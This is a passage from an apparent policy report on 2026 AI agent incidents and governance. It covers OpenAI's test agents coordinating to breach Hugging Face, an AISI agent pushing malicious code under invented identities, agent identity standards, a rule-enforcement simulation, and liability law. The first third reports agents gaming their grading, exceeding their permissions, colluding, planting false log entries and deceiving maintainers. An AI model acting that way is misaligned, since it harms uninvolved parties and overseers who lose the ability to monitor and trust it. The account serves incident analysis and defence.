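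Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 of the agents found each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal server meant only to supply software packages. Around 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The research model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved.

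The agents reached the internet through flaws in the package server and used Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed online. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 units of Hugging Face's dataset-processing system and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure. They copied four private code repositories and some private data. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but it never reached the live service.

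The agents also took over a computing environment that a customer of the cloud company Modal had rented, and stored stolen material in someone's account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name. OpenAI describes the damage by what the agents accessed, not by how much money it cost. OpenAI itself had to rebuild a compromised computing cluster, and it stopped training and using the research model.

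### Why the agents did it

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how they would be graded. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check their logs and fail any agent that had taken a shortcut. They did not need to steal the answers, because within hours of setting up their message board they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task.

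OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. As far as Wijk and colleagues can tell, the agents could have got full marks at any time by submitting the flags they had generated. The attack therefore happened because OpenAI's agents misunderstood OpenAI's own test, and Hugging Face had no part in that misunderstanding.

OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, and Greenblatt (2026) agrees that some agents were looking for them. The difference matters for prevention because better protection of the answers would have done little to stop agents that already had them and were trying to find out how their work would be marked.

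Impossible tasks were a large part of the problem. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly fifty times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The agents divided the work among themselves. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and some agents that were running out of time agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. The agents also interfered with each other. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, heard nothing and went ahead. Another accidentally posted under a different agent's name and set off an action.

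After that, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys so that others could verify their messages. A key could show that two messages came from the same sender, but nothing proved who that sender was. At least one agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier, according to its own account:

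| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI mentions no halt |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network during an ExploitGym test | Traced the activity to the test and let it continue |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the package server, which had crashed | Rebuilt the server, closed one flaw and resumed testing on 7 July |
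| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Suspicious activity inside OpenAI, then Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI admits that the leaders of its incident response didn't grasp the importance of the message board in early July.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but a week passed before anyone knew whose they were. OpenAI's staff then sent Hugging Face the credentials they had found, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Within a day, this exchange established that the agents were OpenAI's.

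The outside investigation had narrow terms. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed seven questions with the investigators, who spent six days on its premises. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, although the investigators write that they note any important removals. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* blames OpenAI for these restrictions and suggests that the law should force companies to accept independent investigators after serious incidents.

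The agents planted false entries in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs while testing a way to disguise their commands. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious ones, but they can't rule out more convincing ones. The logs were also far too long for three people to read, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's proposed change to Hugging Face's code was malicious and deceptive.

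### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He argues that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its way of developing models is a "public nuisance" because it could endanger critical infrastructure and the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

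The complaint accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing its technology without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". The warnings in June and early July support this view, though they concerned OpenAI's own network, not Hugging Face's. It may be harder to show that a break-in at one technology company endangered the public as a whole.

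OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem every major AI developer has found. This is at least partly true. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. But probably few of those were as serious, and OpenAI could still have been careless even if other developers have the same problem.

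### A government test that reached strangers

The agents in the other July incident belonged to a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI was testing seven models on a simulated network and had deliberately given them internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

In the worst case, an agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. The agent also sent malicious files and messages to real people, and tried to hijack other people's coding agents with hidden instructions.

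It also left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. The runs had no channel between them except this public website, through which agents in other runs found and used the accounts and files the agent had left behind.

AISI noticed these actions on 28 July, three days after the first, when its security staff received an alert about unusual data leaving the system. They ended every run within an hour. AISI then told GitHub and other affected parties, and found no evidence of harm in the real world. The main effect seems to have been that strangers spent time dealing with an aggressive, fictitious contributor. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only those strangers' vigilance prevented something worse.

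Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. One agent's sustained effort accounts for most of the actions, and later agents built on what it had left, so the runs were not independent. The counts are therefore weaker evidence of a difference between the models than independent runs would give.

AISI isn't sure when the agent in its test understood that it was dealing with real people, because the agent gave mixed signs. This is a reason to interpret the incident cautiously, since an agent that thought everyone involved was part of the exercise would be easier to correct than one that knew they weren't. Some commentators also wondered whether the recent incidents were publicity stunts to show off powerful new models, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. That is hard to believe of AISI, which sells no models and publicly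 admitted that it hadn't monitored its own test closely enough.

### Bad groups or careless owners

Anderson reads these incidents as evidence that a group of agents can be less safe than its members. In the Hugging Face case, some agents reasoned that they should carry on because their peers were attacking too. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. Most knew the attack was outside their task. The group could also do things that no agent could have done alone. For example, an agent normally shuts down when it submits its answer, but some left behind programs that showed the others what the grading software did next.

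There is no comparison with the same agents working without a message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that found the board had mostly been looking for a way to cheat, as Anderson acknowledges, so the board may have gathered agents that were already willing to break the rules. Agents had also misbehaved before there was a group to join. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent that couldn't open the files it needed for a spreadsheet tried to break through the package server by itself. AISI's worst case was mainly the work of one agent. Not every agent went along with the group, since at least one judged the attack on Hugging Face malicious and stayed out of it.

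Anderson also includes GTG-1002, because the attackers split their work into pieces that each looked harmless. The case shows how checking each agent separately can miss what the group is doing. But people planned the split, so it isn't evidence that agents make each other worse.

The other reading is that the companies running the agents failed. Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, sees deep flaws in the security practices of leading AI developers and in how governments regulate them. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) argues that the word "rogue" hides the more important issues. It also describes how, in May, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board and impersonated its administrator. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before it became public.

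OpenAI ran the ExploitGym tests without an automatic check on the agents' reasoning, but its ordinary security monitoring was on and raised alarms in June and July. Anderson's statement that OpenAI had disabled monitoring is therefore only partly right. Anderson also notes that the tests used models that refused fewer requests. OpenAI says the reasoning check it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, giving the agents the software and instructions from OpenAI's commercial products cut their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI offers this result as reassurance for its customers, but it also means that the company already had an effective precaution and didn't use it in the tests.

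Developers turn off safeguards in such tests to learn what an attacker could do with a model, which they could not learn with every safeguard on. This justifies removing a model's refusals, but not leaving it unwatched or letting it reach other people's computers. AISI accepts much the same criticism. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved.

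The evidence against the companies is stronger, because it consists of dated decisions that they describe themselves, while the effect of the group is inferred from what agents wrote. The two explanations can both be true. Poor supervision explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face. Cooperation helps explain why hundreds attacked at once, and why they needed less than 13 hours to get from a single foothold to several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. If groups do behave worse than their members, developers that test agents one at a time will miss this, however well they supervise each agent.

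### If the target had been a foreign government

Suppose OpenAI's agents had broken into a foreign ministry instead of Hugging Face. No such case is public, so this is reasoning, not evidence.

The ministry would probably have blamed the United States. Its staff would have seen connections from a rented cloud machine, accounts with leaked passwords and public web tools, and much of the trail would have led to American companies. Hundreds of coordinated intruders would have looked like the work of an intelligence service. The true explanation, that software was looking for clues about how its test would be marked, would have sounded made up.

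If the victim had been a government ministry, finding the real source would probably have taken longer than a week. Hugging Face announced the break-in, had OpenAI as a customer, and was willing to compare stolen credentials with it. A ministry might keep the break-in secret, and would be very unlikely to discuss its passwords with a foreign company. OpenAI might then never have connected the 19 July alert to the break-in, because the alert was about OpenAI's own systems.

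There was also no obvious channel for contacting the ministry. OpenAI would presumably have told the American government first, on its lawyers' advice, and officials would then have had to choose between an embassy, a technical contact between cyber agencies and a hotline. The ministry might have publicly accused Washington before any of these channels was ready. Some of GTG-1002's targets really were government agencies, and in that case the channel was a private company, Anthropic. It told the authorities and some of the victims, and about two months after discovering the campaign it publicly blamed a group sponsored by China.

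An American denial would have been difficult to prove. OpenAI's logs were the best evidence, but they contained trade secrets and some false entries. The outside investigators published their findings more than six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. They were Americans working under terms that OpenAI had set, so a hostile government would have had little reason to believe them.

Britain would have been in a worse position if the maintainer AISI's agent tried to deceive had worked for a foreign ministry. It could not have blamed a private company, because its own institute was running the agent. But the agent had used invented identities and an anonymity network, so the ministry might not have traced it to Britain unless Britain admitted responsibility.

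Governments put up with a great deal of spying, so a copied database would more probably lead to a protest, sanctions or a break-in in return than to war. War would be more likely if a ministry already expected an attack because of a crisis, if the agents had entered a system that people's lives depend on, or if the ministry's defences struck back automatically. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the break-in until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out, so it couldn't have called them off in time. A counterattack might well have hit the uninvolved Modal customer whose machine the agents were using.

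## Technical standards for identity, messages and records between agents

Hugging Face took a week to learn whose agents had broken in, and found out only because it compared stolen credentials with OpenAI. Engineers are writing standards that could make it faster to identify an agent's owner, at least when the owner wants the agent to be recognised.

Two agents that don't trust each other need proof of whom each represents and what each has the authority to agree to. They also need messages that both interpret the same way, a record that both accept, and a way to pause or undo an action. By late 2026 engineers had largely settled how agents exchange messages. Formats for proving identity and authority existed, but no widely trusted body issued the proofs. Shared records and ways to pause actions across companies were still mostly proposals.

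### One order, step by step

Two protocols for connecting agents are in wide use, according to *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026). Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. Google introduced it in April 2025, the Linux Foundation has hosted it since June 2025, and version 1.0 came out in 2026. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects an agent to tools such as a database or a calendar.

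Suppose the ministry from the earlier example still wants 500 chairs, and its agent contacts a supplier's agent:

1. The supplier publishes an "agent card" at a standard web address. The card gives the agent's name, its provider, what it can do and how to log in.
2. The ministry's software fetches the card and logs in by the method listed there. A2A doesn't issue credentials, so the two organisations have to arrange those separately.
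3. The ministry's agent sends a message asking for 500 chairs by a certain date.
4. The supplier's agent opens a task with a reference number and a status, such as "working".
5. To check its stock, the supplier's agent uses MCP. Its software asks the warehouse's server for a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. The model picks the stock-checking tool, the software sends the request, and the server returns a number. The software adds that number to the text the model is processing.
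6. If the supplier's agent needs a delivery address, it changes the task's status to "input required" and waits.
7. Once it has the address, it sends a quote and marks the task "completed".

One agent can mislead the other even when both follow every step. The supplier's agent might misstate its stock, like the merchant's agent that hid 40 tents. A2A lets each agent keep its tools and reasoning private, as most firms would want, so the ministry's agent sees the quote but not the stock figure behind it. A status of "completed" shows only that the supplier's agent chose it. If the ministry files an order for 500 chairs and the supplier files one for 50, neither protocol compares the two records.

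MCP gives attackers another place to hide instructions, because tool descriptions go into the same stream of text as everything else an agent reads. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which poisoned descriptions on live MCP servers were highly effective against agents. They also cite a UK AI Security Institute finding that the share of tools on MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later. They suggest that publishers sign each release. A signature lets an agent check who published a tool and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the tool is safe.

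### Whom an agent represents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of information about an agent. Identity binding ties the agent or its actions to a legal person, such as a company. Certification lets others check claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use, and lets the certifier withdraw those claims. An agent ID labels one running copy of the agent and links it to the other information. The ministry would need the binding to know whom to sue, the certificate to know whether the agent may take orders, and the ID to distinguish this copy from the supplier's other copies.

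Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more detailed design from an August 2026 workshop, in which an agent's identifier works like a licence plate. An owner registers its agent with a third party, which can trace the identifier back to the owner if necessary. The agent uses a different identifier with each counterparty, so two suppliers can't easily combine their records to follow one buyer.

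The registry can also hold a profile of the agent that records which model it runs on, what it may do and who authorised it. Whoever deals with the agent decides how much to check. A bookshop might ignore the identifier, while a bank might want to know who the agent's principal is before a large transfer. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive details and disclose them only through legal process after the agent has caused harm.

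Agents are harder to register than cars because an owner can clone an agent, split it into different versions or merge it with another. Hadfield and colleagues therefore want the registration system to track each agent's ancestry. The system would have to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for those that exist for 20 years.

Existing technology covers much of this. Verifiable credentials are signed digital statements that a recipient can check for itself, and Reid and colleagues consider the standards for them mature. But a credential is useful only if the recipient trusts its issuer, and no widely trusted issuer exists for agents. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically, but nobody has the standing or funding to do the same for agents. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult,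 because the issuer has no reliable way to tell everyone who might check it. Existing systems use credentials that expire quickly, which suits short tasks better than agents that run for months.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the problem but has not finished a standard. Early in 2026 it released a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and its AI centre invited firms in finance, health care and education to describe their difficulties, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In October, NIST staff published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), the second post in a series on agent identity. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and defences against them, open for comment until 18 December. The classification would give other standards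 a common vocabulary but would not provide a way to identify agents.

### What an agent may agree to

An agent can prove whom it represents and still exceed its authority. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, the owner notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company then has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

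Short-lived permissions would reduce this risk. If the agent had needed to renew its authority every hour, the old limit would have expired within an hour of the correction. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, proposes narrow, short-lived permissions for calls between agents. Anyone can submit such a draft, so it may never become a standard.

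Payment standards are further along. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, relies on signed statements called mandates. Buyers sign the exact basket and price if they are present, or sign conditions in advance, such as a maximum price, if they will be away. The agent may then buy only within those conditions. Another mandate shows the card network or bank that an agent took part. Mastercard's agent payments in Australia, described earlier, were in commercial use by January 2026, and Visa and Stripe launched similar services around the same time.

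A mandate gives the buyer, the shop and the bank evidence of what the buyer approved. It can stop an agent from exceeding its spending limit, but not from making poor purchases within it. If a hidden instruction led the ministry's agent to pick more expensive chairs that the limit still allowed, the mandate would still be valid.

### What the messages mean, and who keeps the record

A message format that fixes the order of year, month and day would prevent the mix-up over delivery dates described earlier. Standardising the meaning of words is harder. Reid and colleagues point out that a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things to two firms. One firm's deadline might be the day the chairs leave the warehouse, and the other's the day they arrive. A2A can carry structured data but leaves such definitions to its users.

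Firms can build on the standard formats that many have used for decades to exchange electronic orders, but these suit fixed fields better than open-ended negotiation. Reid and colleagues therefore propose that participants agree on a vocabulary, and that both agents send a structured statement of the terms before either commits. The cloud-services buyer in the earlier experiments did something similar without being required to.

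One proposal for records is that each organisation sign an account of what its own agents did, and that a shared log join these accounts. The log has to be tamper-evident, meaning nobody can alter an entry unnoticed. A common method is to store a short fingerprint of the previous entry with each new one. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

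A signature commits a company to its account of events but doesn't make that account true. In the simulated break-in described earlier, signatures would have preserved both agents' contradictory records.

### Pausing and undoing

A2A includes a request to cancel a task, but the other agent may already have finished it, and cancelling an order doesn't bring back a lorry that has already left. Reid and colleagues suggest a clearance period between agreeing a deal and carrying it out, so that an owner can step in. They also suggest delays to slow chains of reactions among many agents. Both would slow deals, which removes part of the reason for using agents.

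A single platform could halt all the agents that trade on it, much as a stock exchange pauses trading, but no mechanism exists to halt agents across platforms. Platform operators would need a way to stop together, a way to coordinate reversing changes, and legal protection from claims by customers who lose money during the halt. Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought the operators together to arrange this.

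### Controls for each level of shared governance

The available controls depend on how much governance the owners share. Reid and colleagues list many of them, including these:

| Need | One organisation runs every agent | Several organisations share rules | No shared rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The owner knows its own agents | A shared system links each agent to a principal | Voluntary credentials, with everyone else treated as untrusted |
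| Authority | As few permissions as the task needs | Human approval of major commitments | Few tools, and limits on what the agent can risk with strangers |
| Meaning | Fixed formats for handing over work | An agreed vocabulary and enforced formats | Fixed formats, with instructions in incoming text ignored |
| Record | The owner's own logs | Signed logs that the participants can join | The owner's own logs and voluntary sharing of incidents |
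| Testing | Tests of the whole system | Joint tests in a shared environment | Tests against simulated hostile agents |
| Stopping | The owner stops its agents | Clearance periods and automatic pauses | Caps on the agent's own actions and spending |

Reid and colleagues say these controls could work in principle, but don't prescribe any of them. In the last column, an owner can do little except restrict its own agent, which makes the agent safer but less useful.

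In May 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, issued guidance called *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Reid and colleagues list it among guidance on governing individual agents. It can help a ministry secure its own agent, but the ministry would still need a way to check a supplier's agent.

The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, looked at the whole system. Their 2026 workshop brought together 40 experts, according to the foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026). The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* lists the five areas for action that came out of it:

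- **Identify:** create standard agent IDs and registries of models.
- **Evaluate:** test how agents behave with other agents, including for conflict and collusion.
- **Monitor:** watch agents continuously and contain problems automatically, at the speed at which the agents act.
- **Report:** share incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- **Incentivise:** use liability, insurance and purchasing rules to reward careful owners.

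Progress in the other areas may depend on the last one, because an owner pays to identify and monitor its agent while other people get much of the benefit. A companion to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* overlaps with this list. Its ten principles for managing the risks of agents include traceable identity, auditability, stability among multiple agents, and the ability to interrupt them. Experts appear to agree on much of what is needed, but they have little evidence of how well it works among agents with different owners.

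### A simulated town with enforced rules

The most direct test so far comes from Hyland-Wood and colleagues at CoordX, which has a commercial interest in the result. The company's protocol lets several parties keep a shared record without a central server. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol, and all three designed the system of rules that runs on it. To limit the effect of this interest, they registered their plans for each study before its main runs, reported every run, and published their code and data.

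They rebuilt Emergence World, a simulated town in which ten agents talk, work, vote and make laws. The agents can also punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. The company Emergence AI had run the original for 15 simulated days with several models and nothing to enforce the laws. When Grok ran the agents, all ten died within four days, amid extreme violence. With GPT-5-mini, all ten also died, but with little violence. With Gemini 3 Flash, all ten survived.

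Emergence AI hadn't released the program, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues wrote a smaller version from its published prompts and logs. They adjusted it until the town turned violent, as the original had, then completed 79 main runs, each lasting two or three simulated days. Every agent ran on the same Grok model, which the researchers chose as the worst case.

In some runs, each action was a signed entry in a record, and a rule blocked any entry that used one of the four crime tools. No crimes took effect in these runs, which was guaranteed if the software worked. When the researchers signed every action but enforced no rule, crime stayed at about the same level as in the town without signed actions.

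Partial limits also worked, but in one run the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and then switched to punching. This suggests that a rule has to cover every harmful action, not only the most common one.

**Punishing crimes afterwards.** In other runs, crimes went ahead, but victims and witnesses could report them. At first they had to go to the police station to do so, and few did. When they could report from anywhere, they reported about a third of crimes. The signed record proved 92 per cent of those reports, compared with 42 per cent when proof depended on witnesses. Over five runs of each kind, there were 118 crimes with the record and 154 without it.

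The record may not have caused that difference, because the researchers told one group of agents that a reported crime would always be proven and the other only that it might be. Either the certain proof or the warning could have reduced crime.

One agent, Anchor, committed 86 per cent of the crimes in these runs and received 54 of the 57 punishments. Its instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict", and punished agents typically committed their next crime one simulated hour later. An agent gained 80 points of influence from a crime and lost 210 if a report was proven. Only a third of crimes were reported, so even if every report was proven, the expected loss was about 70 points, less than the gain. The result is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would respond to a penalty that outweighed its gains.

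**A dishonest host.** The last study divided the agents among three organisations. In half the runs, one of them, Org C, hosted the town, blocked crimes and judged reports. In the other half, all three held the record, and an action took effect only if both of the other organisations approved it. The researchers then programmed Org C to let its own agents' crimes through, delete them from its log, and accuse innocent agents from the other organisations. The totals for five runs of each kind were:

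| Who enforced the rules | Crimes that took effect | Crime attempts refused | False accusations upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest host | 0 | 69 | None made |
| Dishonest host | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, all honest | 0 | 88 | None made |
| Shared record, Org C cheating | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

An honest central host did as well as the shared record. When the host was dishonest, 71 crimes by its own agents passed, and all 42 complaints about them failed. The same cheating did not work under the shared record.

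Hyland-Wood and colleagues expected this from the design and treated it as a check that the set-up worked. The agents' behaviour was less predictable. Agents from the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the host had upheld none. They didn't try to retaliate more than usual, and no agent proposed expelling one of Org C's agents. An owner therefore shouldn't count on its agent to notice that a platform is cheating.

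The voting rule also depended on having three organisations, only one of which cheated. An accusation succeeded if every organisation except the accused's confirmed it, so two cheating organisations could have convicted the third. With only two organisations, the accuser could have confirmed its own accusation. The accused could have pointed out that no signed record of the crime existed, but no third party could have settled the dispute. Each organisation could also have vetoed the others' legitimate actions, though Org C never tried this. Two rival governments would face both problems.

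The study also has limits common in research on agents. It used one model and only three to five runs of each kind, and Anchor dominated the results. The agents couldn't attack the protocol, which has had no external security audit. The rules blocked 4 of the 39 tools, and nobody measured how much useful work such rules would prevent in a real business. The rules also couldn't verify whether a permitted message was true.

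### Where standards stop helping

**Identifiers will spread only if enough businesses require them.** If 5 per cent of buyers' agents carry identifiers, a supplier that refuses the rest loses 95 per cent of its orders from agents. It will probably accept everyone, which leaves owners with little reason to register. Once 95 per cent of agents carry identifiers, the supplier loses few orders by refusing the rest. A large marketplace or card network could force the change by requiring identifiers from every agent at once, but there would still be no obvious organisation to issue them to agents that people run on their own computers.

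Registration also has to identify each agent's owner. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 agents each. If a reputation system counts every agent separately, one owner can use its agents to give itself dozens of recommendations.

Attackers won't identify themselves. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face using other people's leaked credentials, so an identity check could have led investigators to the wrong people.

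**Records can reveal secrets.** In the CoordX system, every party receives a copy of every entry, so if a buyer's agent records its maximum price, the seller can read it. Encrypting the contents doesn't hide who exchanges entries, or when, from the computers that pass them along, and two ministries might want to hide that they are talking.

A party can instead keep its log private and share only a fingerprint of each entry. In a dispute, it reveals the entry and the other side checks that the fingerprint matches. If the entry is easy to guess, such as a price between 1 and 100, the party has to mix in a long random number before making the fingerprint. Otherwise the other side could work out the price by trying every possibility. The party then can't change an entry and later reveal it without being caught, but it can still refuse to open the log.

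**Governments may reject a foreign registry.** Hadfield and colleagues propose that a third party reveal an agent's owner through legal process, but this leaves open whose courts would decide. A ministry that depended on an American registry would risk American officials identifying its agents or cancelling their credentials.

Each government could run its own registry and recognise the others', as governments do with passports. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* suggests that maritime law may offer another model. A ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it, although owners can choose a country with lenient rules. Neither arrangement would stop a government from vouching for its own attackers, as some governments do when they give their spies false passports.

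**If most organisations use the same software for A2A, a single bug could expose all of them.** The NotPetya malware entered thousands of machines through an update to one accounting program. Using several independently written programs would reduce this risk, unless the flaw were in the standard itself.

Approving agents one at a time can also give false reassurance. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, warned NIST that a scheme that certifies only individual agents would approve a system whose agents do harm together. The two Amazon booksellers' programs could still have raised the price of the book about flies to $23 million if they had carried valid identifiers, exchanged prices in an agreed format and kept accurate logs.

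## Laws and agreements between governments on autonomous agents

An identifier can show which company owns an agent, but the law determines that company's obligations to anyone the agent deals with or harms. If the agent acts for a government, other governments may take up the dispute, and no court has automatic authority over all of them.

### When an agent's deal binds its owner

The clearest rules are about contracts. In July 2024 the UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a model law on contracts made by software, which it published with a guide for lawmakers (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law has no force until a country enacts it. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution without a vote recommending that all states consider enacting this one (*Model Law on Automated Contracting*, 2024).

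Under the model law, a contract isn't invalid just because no person reviewed it. The two parties can agree on a procedure for attributing the software's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to whoever uses the software to carry it out, even if the result was unexpected.

If the ministry's purchasing agent orders 5,000 chairs instead of 500, the order counts as the ministry's own. But the supplier can't rely on it if the ministry could not reasonably have expected the order and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the ministry didn't expect it. If the ministry had asked for quotes on 500 chairs, the supplier should probably have known that it didn't expect an order for 5,000.

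The company that cut its agent's server budget from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation would be in a weaker position, because the seller couldn't have known about the cut. A supplier that hid an instruction in its quote would be in the weakest position. It knew that the ministry didn't expect its agent to obey it, so the supplier probably couldn't enforce the resulting order.

The model law's articles don't specify whose knowledge counts when both sides use agents and no person reads the messages. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in 2020, in *Quoine v B2C2*. A fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine had let B2C2's trading program sell at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed the trades once its staff noticed. The court ruled for B2C2. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program, since the program only did what he had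 written. One judge dissented, reasoning that any sensible trader who saw the price would have recognised a mistake. The majority's test would be hard to apply to a language model, because nobody writes down in advance how it will respond to a price.

### When an agent causes damage

Many victims have no contract with the agent's owner, but in common-law countries such as Britain and the United States they can usually sue for negligence. They have to show that the owner owed them a duty of care and didn't take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their loss.

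Owners can't easily avoid liability by blaming their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal awarded an Air Canada customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages after the airline's chatbot gave the customer wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. UNCITRAL's model law has a similar rule for contracts, under which a party can't escape a legal duty solely because it used an automated system.

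What counts as reasonable care is less certain. An owner may argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did, but that argument is weaker if the owner had been warned, as OpenAI was before the Hugging Face break-in. California's suit over that attack may produce an early ruling.

Strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness, would avoid this argument. New European Union rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, make producers strictly liable for defective software. But only individuals can claim under them, so they would not help a company whose network an agent had damaged.

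### When an act counts as a state's

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules on state responsibility in 2001. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them. Under them, a state is responsible for an act that is legally attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

When an official runs an AI agent as part of the job, the state is acting through the official, much as it does when a soldier fires a missile. The commission's rules on attribution also don't require the harm to have been foreseeable. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* therefore overstates the gap in state responsibility when it argues that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state and that states usually answer only for foreseeable harm. Foreseeability does matter for some of the obligations that a state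 might have breached, such as due diligence, a duty to take reasonable steps to stop harm to other countries. According to Just Security, this duty arguably covers agents that private companies develop or use on a state's territory.

The gap is real when a private company runs the agent. Suppose a ministry hires a security contractor after several break-ins. The contractor's agent traces the intruders to a server that belongs to a foreign shipping firm, enters it and wipes it. The firm had done nothing wrong, because the intruders had taken over its server too. Whether the damage counts as the state's act depends on what the ministry did:

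| What the ministry did | Is the damage the state's act? |
|---|---|
| Told the contractor to disable the server | Yes |
| Hired the contractor only to protect the ministry's own network | Probably not |
| Controlled the operation while it was happening | Yes, even if the agent ignored a particular instruction |
| Gave the contractor official powers of cyber defence by law | Yes, even if the contractor exceeded them while using them |
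| Adopted the attack as its own afterwards | Yes |

The second answer comes from the commission's commentary, under which a state that gives outsiders a lawful job does not generally take on the risk that they will do it unlawfully. A real order might be vague, such as "stop the break-ins", and fall between the first two rows. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the operation. Such control is harder to prove when an agent chooses its own methods, so a ministry might answer for less if it supervised less. The duty of due diligence reduces the incentive to supervise less but doesn't remove it.

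The shipping firm would also need to show that the state had breached an obligation, and governments disagree about what counts as a breach. France holds that a cyberattack on systems in its territory can violate its sovereignty, while Britain has argued since 2018 that no such general rule exists for cyberspace.

The firm's best option would probably be to sue the contractor for negligence. If the firm sued the ministry in the courts of the firm's own country, the ministry might claim immunity as part of a foreign state. Normally, only the firm's government could bring an international claim.

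That government could also take countermeasures, which are acts that would be unlawful if they weren't a response to another state's breach. They must not involve force and must be proportionate to the injury. Before taking them, the injured state must ask the other to stop and must offer to negotiate, except in urgent cases. If it has blamed the wrong state, it becomes responsible for the harm it does. An agent that retaliates within seconds would skip both steps and have little time to check that it had identified the right state.

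### Seven pledges on nuclear weapons

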